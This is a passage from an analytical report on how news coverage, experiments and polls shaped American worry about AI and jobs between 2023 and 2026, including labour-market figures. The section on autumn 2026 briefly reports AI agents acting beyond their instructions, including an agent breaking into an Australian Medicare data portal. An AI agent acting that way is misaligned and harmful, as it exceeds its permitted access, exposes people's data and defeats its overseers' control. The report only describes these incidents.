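| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

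Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the 0.18 in the second row were clearly different from zero. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. The extinction headlines therefore had a small but repeatable effect on belief in catastrophe.

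The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June study. In that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had seen. Interviews that focus on a machine takeover probably don't make viewers less worried about their jobs. However, critics may also be concerned about journalists and politicians. A legislative committee has limited time, so discussing extinction leaves less for other subjects, even though a survey respondent can rate both dangers as serious.

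The headlines were also more alarming than the coverage most people see. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a study of global reporting, which found that most headlines about AI are neutral and that negative ones outnumber positive ones among the rest. Readers rarely see five warnings of extinction in a row, but they may see one a week for years, and a single session can't measure the effect of such repeated exposure.

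### Experiments on job loss

Forecasting that AI will replace workers sooner may not make people more afraid, although the near date gave Dario Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment within one to five years much of its force. In March 2024, a year before his forecast, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast. All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

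UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that the three forecasts together raised worry about unemployment modestly. Only the forecast for 2060 raised it significantly on its own. Menon and Zhang suggested that readers found this forecast more credible than a claim of imminent upheaval. They may be right, but the groups given near and distant dates did not differ significantly from each other, so it is safer to conclude that the date made little difference. The forecasts hardly changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or other policies.

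The university's headline overstates this result. The experiment found that a forecast did little to increase people's worry, not that they had none. By March 2024 Americans had been reading about ChatGPT for more than a year, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) says many experts predict widespread automation in the near future. The control group had presumably heard such predictions too. Menon and Zhang therefore measured the effect of one more warning, and earlier warnings may have had a larger effect.

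Arguments about jobs had clearer effects on what people wanted from government. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for AI. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read no statement. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave two arguments for their view. An AI model sorted these arguments by topic. The figures are percentage-point differences from the control group.

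| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of participants who wanted politicians to act from 64% in the control group to about 71%. Its effect on mentions of job loss was nearly twice as large, as one would expect from framing, which works partly by bringing some considerations to mind before others. Some participants may simply have repeated what they had just read, so the increase doesn't show that more people had come to expect job losses. Battiston and colleagues had asked about that before anyone read a statement, and 66% of the control group already thought that AI would reduce employment.

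The balanced statement moved people in the same direction as the pessimistic one, about half as far or a little more. An interview that gives equal time to cures for cancer and mass unemployment may likewise leave its audience more worried.

Battiston and colleagues also offered their participants real petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by about 3 percentage points, and the pessimistic one did not raise it. Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign, mostly the balanced petition. The statements also narrowed disagreement, because people who started out hopeful about AI responded more to the pessimistic statement and people who started out gloomy responded more to the optimistic one.

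Information can also calm people. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that a majority of Americans and Germans saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. When the researchers gave some of them scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect jobs, their concern fell, though the response depended on what they already believed. If reassuring research reduces worry, part of the worry must rest on what people have heard about the economy, not only on what they see at work.

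In other experiments, Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs told people in Britain and the United States about a future in which AI either replaced human labour or created new jobs. Those who read about replacement had less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to take part in decisions about AI, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. The release doesn't give the size of the effect. It also doesn't mention a group that read neither scenario, which would be needed to tell whether the bad news lowered trust or the good news raised it.

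This is hard to reconcile with the petition results, where the pessimistic statement did not discourage people. One difference is that the fictional politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment promised to do something about the job losses. People may withdraw from politics when they hear only that machines will replace them, but stay engaged when someone also offers a remedy. No experiment has compared the two messages directly.

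Warnings about a person's own job may affect opinions differently from warnings about the country. Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* found that giving American workers information about the probability of losing a job to automation changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistribution in general. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss registered an experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that would show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, one about technology helping them, or one on an unrelated economics topic. They had posted no results at that point.

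Trippenbach and colleagues, who want more public pressure for AI regulation, tested which warnings about AI people find most compelling. In October 2025 they gave 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and those about human extinction did worst. This is not evidence that messages about jobs change minds, since people may choose the message they already agree with. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs also seldom saw them as a reason for political action, and tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility.

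### Late-night comedy

There seems to be no published study of how late-night television affects people's views of AI. The nearest evidence is about climate change. For *Climate as Comedy* (2015), Brewer and McKnight randomly assigned 424 students in the spring of 2013 to watch one of three one-minute clips. In one, Jon Stewart reported on *The Daily Show* that research partly funded by the Koch brothers, two oil billionaires, had confirmed that the world was warming. In another, Stephen Colbert covered the same research in character as a conservative talk-show host. The control group watched a clip from *Finding Bigfoot*.

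Students were more certain that global warming was happening after watching Stewart. Colbert had a similar effect, although some viewers took his act at face value and thought he doubted climate change, according to National Geographic's *To challenge misguided beliefs about science, try satire*.

Brewer and McKnight then tested a segment from John Oliver's *Last Week Tonight*, broadcast a month before his interview with Stephen Hawking. Oliver staged a debate between three climate sceptics and 97 scientists to mock news programmes that give each side one guest. *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* reports another randomised experiment, in which people who watched the segment believed more strongly in global warming and in scientists' agreement about it. The effect on what they thought scientists believed was greater among people with little interest in the environment.

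These experiments make it plausible that Stewart's monologues about AI affected some viewers, at least briefly, but they don't show how much. Nearly all the students in the first experiment were between 18 and 24, and 90% were white. They also watched because a researcher asked them to, whereas people at home choose their programmes. The audience for satirical news is unusually young, educated and liberal, and follows public affairs more closely than most people do. If such segments work best on people with little interest in the subject, large effects are unlikely in a typical Daily Show audience.

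A segment's effect also depends on its subject. Stewart and Oliver were passing on a finding that nearly all climate scientists accept, and Brewer and McKnight thought Oliver's segment might have worked partly by telling viewers about that agreement. No comparable agreement exists about AI and jobs. A comedian can show executives looking forward to smaller workforces, but can't truthfully tell viewers that nearly all economists expect mass unemployment.

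Surveys have also linked watching The Daily Show and The Colbert Report to paying more attention to science news, most strongly among the least educated viewers. The programmes may have made viewers curious about science, or they may have attracted people who already were. Most of what is known about news coverage and worry is ambiguous in the same way.

### Whether the coverage or the worry came first

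Experiments show that coverage can change people's answers, but they don't show that it caused the 2023 jump in concern. Hinton's 60 Minutes interview reached about 3% of Americans. If it moved viewers' opinions by 6.7 percentage points, as the pessimistic statement did for participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, it would have shifted national opinion by about 0.2 points (0.03 × 6.7). Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. No single broadcast could have caused that rise, but months of coverage that reached most of the country might have.

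Some of the coverage may also have followed public worry, because editors commission more stories on subjects that people already read and talk about. Checking this would require measuring both often enough to see which rose first, and Pew's two surveys, more than seven months apart, are too few.

Worried people may also seek out worrying news. Before Soares spoke to the Harvard audience, 93% of the 89 people polled agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence. Afterwards, 96% agreed. The two polls were more than two years apart, so the comparison is loose, but the 23-point gap between the audience and the voters is far larger than the 3-point change during the event. A survey comparing people who attended with people who did not would have made the talk seem responsible for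 opinions its audience already held.

Surveys that follow the same people over time give slightly better evidence about whether news changes opinions. In an American panel survey, Brewer and colleagues found that people's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI later changed. The later change can't have caused the earlier reading, but something else may have caused both. A programmer, for instance, reads more technology news than most people and also has more reason to revise an opinion of AI when a new model comes out.

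New products are the hardest explanation to separate from coverage, because journalists write about a chatbot in the same weeks that people start using it. Using one doesn't seem to frighten people. In a randomised experiment, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk of losing their jobs than the others, and they liked the technology more. If that was also true of Americans in 2023, trying ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the rise in concern. News of what ChatGPT could do might explain it, whether people heard that news on television or from a colleague.

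The difference between French and German speakers in the Swiss survey comes closest to a natural test of whether news coverage changes opinions about AI, but a proper test would need a count of what each group's newspapers and broadcasters reported between the two surveys.

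## Opinion from 2024 to late 2026

After the jump in 2023, national concern about AI barely changed. Pew found 51% of Americans more concerned than excited in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. But young adults grew much more worried, while people in their fifties and early sixties became less worried. Democrats became more concerned than Republicans. More people expected job losses, and in 2026 more workers feared for their own jobs.

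### Concern by age

The first three columns of figures in this table, from McClain and Park, show the share who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The last two show the share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years.

| Age | Concerned, 2024 | Concerned, 2025 | Concerned, 2026 | Fewer jobs, 2024 | Fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 47% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
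| 30–49 | 47% | 48% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 52% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 63% |
| All adults | 51% | 50% | 52% | 64% | 71% |

In 2024, concern rose with age. By 2026 that pattern had gone, and people aged 50 to 64 were the least concerned age group. Concern among them fell nine points, which offset much of the 16-point rise among adults under 30. If a quarter of Pew's 3,488 respondents in 2026 were aged 50 to 64, the margin of error for that group was a little over 3 points, and nearly 5 for a change between two surveys of that size. The nine-point fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the four-point rise among people aged 30 to 49 could be.

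It is unclear why people aged 50 to 64 became less worried. The share of them predicting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, so they still expected job losses. They may have got used to AI, but other age groups had just as long to do so.

Among adults under 30, concern and the expectation of job losses rose together, and the share mainly excited about AI fell from 19% to 11%. Many were looking for a first job while employers were hiring few new staff, so they had a reason to worry that didn't apply to most older workers. But Pew's question about concern and excitement doesn't mention work, and young adults have other complaints about AI. McClain and Park note that young adults largely expect it to make creativity and human connection scarcer.

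### Two years of improvement, then a reversal

In at least one poll, concern dipped after 2023 instead of holding steady. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Whether the 2026 result looks like a sharp turn against AI or almost no change therefore depends on whether it is compared with 2025 or 2023.

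Among people aged 18 to 29, the "more harm" share rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. It was already climbing while the national figure was still below its 2023 level. The share of this age group with no trust at all in companies to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29% to 41% in a single year. Among all adults, 27% had at least some trust, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024.

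Quinnipiac University, which polls by telephone, found a larger change over a similar period. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that in April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 38% expected more good than harm. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 55% and 34% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion rather than from people who changed their minds.

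The share of people who are negative about AI depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. The economist Max Roser compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Only 9% were positive in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which both offered a middle answer. In an October poll that asked whether AI was good or bad for society, 42% chose good and 57% bad.

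Roser left out polls of people who sign up online to answer surveys, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a panel recruited by random sampling, 3% agreed.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

The share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose in polls by Pew, Quinnipiac University and Bentley-Gallup. Pew asks about the next 20 years and Bentley-Gallup about the next ten, while Quinnipiac sets no date and asks about "job opportunities". Quinnipiac also asks workers how concerned they are that AI may make their own jobs obsolete, and Gallup separately asks workers whether they worry that technology will do so.

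| Question | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs in 20 years (McClain and Park) | 64% in 2024 | 71% |
| Fewer jobs in 10 years (Gallup) | 75% in 2024, 73% in 2025 | 79% |
| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 56% in 2025 | 70% |
| Own job obsolete because of AI (Quinnipiac University) | 21% in 2025 | 30% |
| Own job obsolete because of technology (Saad) | 20% in 2025 | 27% |

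Workers' fear for their own jobs was flat for two years before it rose. Quinnipiac University found it at 21% in April 2025, which it described as essentially unchanged since May 2023, and Gallup found it at 22% in August 2023. ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 therefore did not lastingly raise this fear between 2023 and 2025. The seven-point rise that Saad reported in 2026 would only just exceed what chance could explain if Gallup's sample was as small as the 491 workers it interviewed in 2023. Quinnipiac University's nine-point rise, from separate samples of 800 or more workers, makes it much more likely that the change was real.

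Dario Amodei forecast mass unemployment during that year, in May 2025, but in Menon and Zhang's experiment such forecasts had only a modest effect on worry. People were also seeing more of what AI could do. Quinnipiac University found that the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and for research from 37% to 51%. Gallup found that the share who thought AI gave worse financial advice than a person fell by six points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who thought it gave worse medical advice fell by five. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person rather than better, which is enough to make a job feel less safe if AI is also cheaper.

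White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer job opportunities (71% and 73%). The share who expected fewer ranged from 57% of people born before 1946 to 81% of adults born in 1997 or later.

People can also expect AI to help the economy without helping workers. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an index based on more than 7,300 online responses in October 2026. People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who thought it would not by 10 percentage points, but people who thought AI would not create more jobs outnumbered those who thought it would by 30.4 points. These results are only as reliable as the online sample.

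### Why fewer people fear for themselves

In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs. The gap had widened from 35 to 40 percentage points in a year. Proportionally, though, the share of workers concerned about their own jobs grew by more than two fifths, while the share of Americans expecting fewer opportunities grew by a quarter.

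Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, thought people were more willing to predict a tougher job market than "to picture themselves on the losing end". People may also feel safer about their own jobs because they know their own work in detail, including the parts a machine would do badly, and know other people's work mainly from the news. If so, their confidence may be partly justified.

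Some of the gap comes from differences between the questions. The October poll in Roser's comparison used more closely matched questions. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 49% thought it was bad for them personally. This eight-point gap is much smaller, although the questions cover AI in general, not only jobs. The poll surveyed 2,545 adults with a margin of error of 2 points (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026), so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

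More people report worry about AI taking jobs when a poll asks about their whole household. In June 2026 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 53% of Americans worried AI could put them or another member of their household out of work, while 37% were not concerned, according to The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026). This is compatible with 30% of workers being concerned about their own jobs. If someone in a household of two workers had a 30% chance of worrying about each job, and the two worries were independent, the chance of worrying about at least one would be 51% (1 − 0.7²). The figure would be lower in practice because households often have one worker or none, and because someone who fears for one job probably fears for the other. But parents may worry more about a grown child's job than about their own, which would raise it.

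Accounts of the same poll differ on who was most worried. In *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, da Costa gives the sample as 4,531 and describes graduates as the most afraid. The American Bazaar, however, reports that worry was broadly similar across education levels. Both report that half of graduates used AI regularly.

In four Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, concludes that using AI raises anxiety except where managers handle it well. The surveys alone can't establish this, because people whose work AI can do probably both use it more and have more to fear from it. In the British experiment by Haslberger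 and colleagues, people who used generative AI became no more afraid for their jobs. But the experiment was one short session, and months of watching AI do one's own work might have a different effect.

People who did not use AI could be uneasy about it too. According to Sanders, many told Gallup in February 2026 that they preferred to work without it, had ethical objections or worried about data privacy.

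### Fear of not finding work

Since July 2022, Pew has asked Americans how concerned they are about people who want to work being unable to find jobs. Brown and Rothschild give all 11 results. The share who were very concerned stayed between 27% and 31% until January 2024, so this worry did not jump in 2023 along with concern about AI. It reached 40% by September 2024, after a rise in unemployment, and 48% in the survey of 28 September to 4 October 2026, the highest so far.

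Weak hiring is a more likely cause of the latest increases than unemployment, because the unemployment rate fell during 2026. The question doesn't mention AI, so the 48% includes people who blame tariffs, interest rates or the government.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people how likely they would be to find another job within three months if they lost their present one. In September 2026, the average answer was 46%. The lowest on record was 43.1%, in December 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The New York Fed's *Labor Market Expectations Deteriorate as Job Finding Expectations Reach Series Low* (2026) called that figure the second record low in six months.

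In that December survey, workers put their chance of losing their job in the next 12 months at 15.2% on average. If losing a job and finding another were independent, the average worker would have about a 9% chance of losing one and still being out of work three months later (0.152 × 0.569). Workers were therefore more pessimistic about finding a new job than about losing their current one, which matches official figures showing few layoffs and little hiring. Brown and Rothschild suggested that fear of AI might already be lowering people's confidence, but weak hiring alone could also produce these answers.

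### Democrats overtake Republicans

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in both 2021 and 2023, by about 15 points, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats. Because the national figure hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, Republicans must have become less concerned and Democrats more.

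Other polls in 2026 also found Democrats more worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from the same month. Pew Research Center (2026) breaks down the results of its July survey on the economy by party.

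| Question in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Roser) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Very concerned about AI's role in the economy (Pew Research Center) | 53% | 45% | 8 |
| Worried about a job in the household (The American Bazaar) | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| AI bad for society (ABC News) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
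| AI's risks very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Very concerned about people unable to find jobs (Pew Research Center) | 57% | 29% | 28 |

Pew usually counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters, which tends to make the parties look more alike. Even so, the largest party gap in the table comes from a Pew question that doesn't mention AI. Americans commonly rate the economy worse when the other party holds the White House, so part of the Democrats' worry about work probably reflects their view of President Trump.

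The same may be true of AI, because Trump promoted it and called warnings about it a "hoax". In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither.

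The parties agreed more about jobs. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI carried a high risk of eliminating many jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said protecting workers should be an extremely or very important goal of the government's approach to AI, with similar shares in each party. The parties disagreed more about whether the government should prioritize limiting environmental damage or competing with other countries.

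### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. Across them, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. IT-Online lists the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece as the countries where about half of adults were mainly concerned. India (19%) and South Korea (16%) were at the low end, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*.

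Pew asked about jobs in its next survey, which covered 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that pessimism about jobs was more common than optimism worldwide, and that concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries. One reason may be that richer countries have more of the office work that chatbots can do. But South Korea, which is also rich, had the lowest concern of the countries that eWeek names, so income can't be the whole explanation.

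Another survey, which GZERO Media (2026) covered in June, asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazil was among the most worried countries in Pew's survey but among the most hopeful in this one. Brazilians may have changed their minds in a year, or they may expect AI to improve society and still be uneasy about it in daily life.

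### Why autumn 2026 is a different case

In 2026 the public began to hear about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software and websites, doing things nobody had asked them to do. By that autumn, people who worried about AI systems escaping control were no longer worried only about the future. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

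These incidents can't explain the rise in fear about jobs Quinnipiac University found in March, or the cooling Gallup found in early May, because both surveys came before the summer. General opinion of AI didn't get clearly worse afterwards either. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after warnings about rogue agents, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. In Pew's surveys, the share very concerned about AI's role in the economy was 49% in July and 50% at the start of October. Most people inclined to worry may have been worried already, or they may have seen the incidents as a problem for security rather than for their own lives or the economy.

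Fear of human extinction is the exception. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tested news items in 2023, has kept asking Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction. It counts those who mention AI, robots or computers unprompted.

| Survey | Mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

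Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives a sample size of 300. With random samples of that size, the ten-point rise during 2026 would have a margin of error of about seven points, so it would probably be real. But the respondents were volunteers from Prolific, and people who do paid tasks online may follow AI more closely than most, so the title's claim about "the US public" is too strong. The post's author describes the method as rough, warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and doubts that the 34% means much in isolation. The rise is more informative than the level, because the Observatory used the same question and website throughout.

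The author suggested that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer", with its media attention, had caused the latest increase. The timing fits, but the previous survey was in December 2025, so the rise could have begun months before the first incident. People may also include AI in a list of three because they have just seen it in the news, rather than because they expect it to kill everyone.

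Larger polls that named the danger found more concern. In September, Quinnipiac University found 38% of respondents very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked about several risks, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, about half as many as saw a high risk to many jobs. The most common fear was of AI hacking secure computer systems, which 73% rated a high risk. People knew of real cases by then, but without an earlier result for the same question, it is impossible to tell how much those cases added to the concern.

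Most people wanted AI companies to slow down or pause. In a Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options on the pace of development, 47% said companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

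Worry about employment could still be anticipatory when worry about security no longer was, because an agent breaking into a computer system is not evidence that AI is destroying jobs. For some people, though, worry about jobs wasn't anticipatory either. In an August poll that Berkowitz mentions, more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Even after a summer of news about agents, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about agents acting on their own.

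## Jobs and wages across the economy since ChatGPT

By late 2026, four years after ChatGPT came out, AI had not eliminated enough American jobs to show in national employment figures. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, and employers were laying off very few people. Narrower measures, such as pay in some occupations exposed to AI and benefit claims by graduates in California, show signs that AI has already had an effect. But economists disagree about the pay, and other causes could explain much of the rise in claims.

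### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, has looked for AI's effects in the occupational mix, meaning the shares of all workers employed in each occupation. If AI were replacing bookkeepers and copywriters on a large scale, those occupations would make up a falling share of employment and others a rising share. The Lab adds these changes together in an index:

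index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |new share − old share|

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts the same as a rise. Suppose there are only three occupations, with 50%, 30% and 20% of workers, and the shares become 47%, 31% and 22%. The changes are 3, 1 and 2 points, which add up to 6, and half of that gives an index of 3%. The formula halves the sum because anyone who changes occupation counts twice, as a loss in the old one and a gain in the new one. An index of 3% means that at least three workers in every hundred would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

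The mix is always changing, so the index means little without a comparison. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, a summary of the Lab's October 2025 report, compares the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT than in the earlier periods. But the change had already sped up before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the acceleration and may have added little to it. Some of the difference could also be noise, because the index counts random variation in the government's survey as change, and fewer households answer that survey now than in the 1990s.

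The index also doesn't show which jobs are growing or shrinking. The Lab therefore sorted occupations by AI exposure and found that the shares of workers in high, medium and low exposure jobs had barely changed. People from exposed jobs also hadn't become a larger share of the unemployed. This second check matters because if every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the shares would stay the same and the index would be zero.

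The Lab found much the same in its later updates. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, which summarises a Fortune story from early 2026, reports that people from jobs highly exposed to AI were staying unemployed no longer than before. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that by June 2026 the Lab still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, and that it thought AI had changed the content of jobs more than it had eliminated them.

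These results are strong evidence against mass replacement but weak evidence about small occupations. Brookings says the method could miss a small disruption but would detect a very large one. For example, if an occupation employs one in a thousand workers, and half the people in it lose their jobs and move to other occupations, the index rises by only 0.05 points.

The comparison with computers and the internet is reassuring about the first three years, but it can't show that AI will keep spreading at their pace. Those technologies took decades to change workplaces, partly because firms had to buy equipment and reorganise. A chatbot needs no new equipment, yet the Lab found little relation between the jobs in which AI could save time and the jobs in which people were using Anthropic's Claude. They used it mostly for coding and writing, while privacy rules, legal liability and poor data held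 back use in other jobs. About half of the use of Claude's chatbot helped people do a task, but 77% of the tasks that businesses built into their own software with Claude were for automation. If this automated use grows, the first three years will be a poor guide to AI's later effects.

Slides from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago show that occupations Frey and Osborne had rated at high or moderate risk of computerisation lost employment from 2019, while low-risk occupations gained. Employment also grew overall in the occupations with the highest AI applicability, a score for how much of the work AI can do or assist. Employment of management analysts, for example, grew by 25.9%. However, the period began before both the pandemic and ChatGPT, so some of this growth may have come before ChatGPT's release. Within each of Frey and Osborne's risk groups, some occupations grew and others shrank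 substantially, so the group averages are a poor guide to any one occupation.

### Few layoffs and little hiring

American employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls in November 2026 than in October, when analysts had expected about 90,000 more. The monthly figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so the drop is too small to show that employment actually fell, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics also cut 78,000 jobs from its estimates for September and October. Rainey reports that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, though neither sector is an obvious place to look for job losses from chatbots. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, partly because of heavy investment in AI, and construction gained 8,000. National totals therefore include jobs that AI creates as well as any it destroys.

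New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the fewest since May 1969. An economist quoted by ABC News distrusted the number because adjusting for Thanksgiving is difficult, but the four-week average was also very low, at 194,000, and claims had not passed 230,000 in any week of the year. The chart in *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) shows the four-week average peaking at about 251,000 in June 2023. Layoffs have thus become rarer while AI has spread through workplaces.

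Hiring was much weaker than job openings. Employers hired 5.365 million people in October, equal to 3.4% of all jobs and 104,000 fewer than in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Employers had more vacancies than at any time since May 2024, and Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services, two fields vulnerable to AI, led the increase. This is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were rapidly replacing office workers. In September, online job advertisements rose above their level of a year before for the first time in almost four years, according to the economist Guy Berger's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026).

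A little arithmetic shows how layoffs and unemployment can both be low while people struggle to find work. Suppose that each month 1% of workers lose their jobs and 25% of unemployed people find one. If nobody enters or leaves the labour force, unemployment settles at the level where the two flows match:

unemployment rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 25) = 3.8%

Now suppose that layoffs and hiring both fall by a fifth, so that 0.8% of workers lose their jobs each month and 20% of unemployed people find one. The unemployment rate is still 3.8%, or 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 20). Workers are less likely to lose their jobs, but unemployed people now take an average of five months to find one instead of four. Workers' answers to the New York Fed fit this pattern, since workers were more pessimistic about finding a new job than about losing the one they had.

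AI is only one possible reason for weak hiring. Employers added an average of 9,700 jobs a month in 2025, which ABC News attributes to high interest rates and unpredictable tariffs. Job growth improved in 2026 while AI was becoming much more capable, so AI was probably not the main cause of the weak hiring, though it may have contributed. Brown reports that in November a services company told the Institute for Supply Management, which surveys businesses monthly, "Business is growing, but we're utilizing AI to cover the workload". Such a company employs fewer people than it would without AI, but we can't tell from one company's remark how common this is.

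### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

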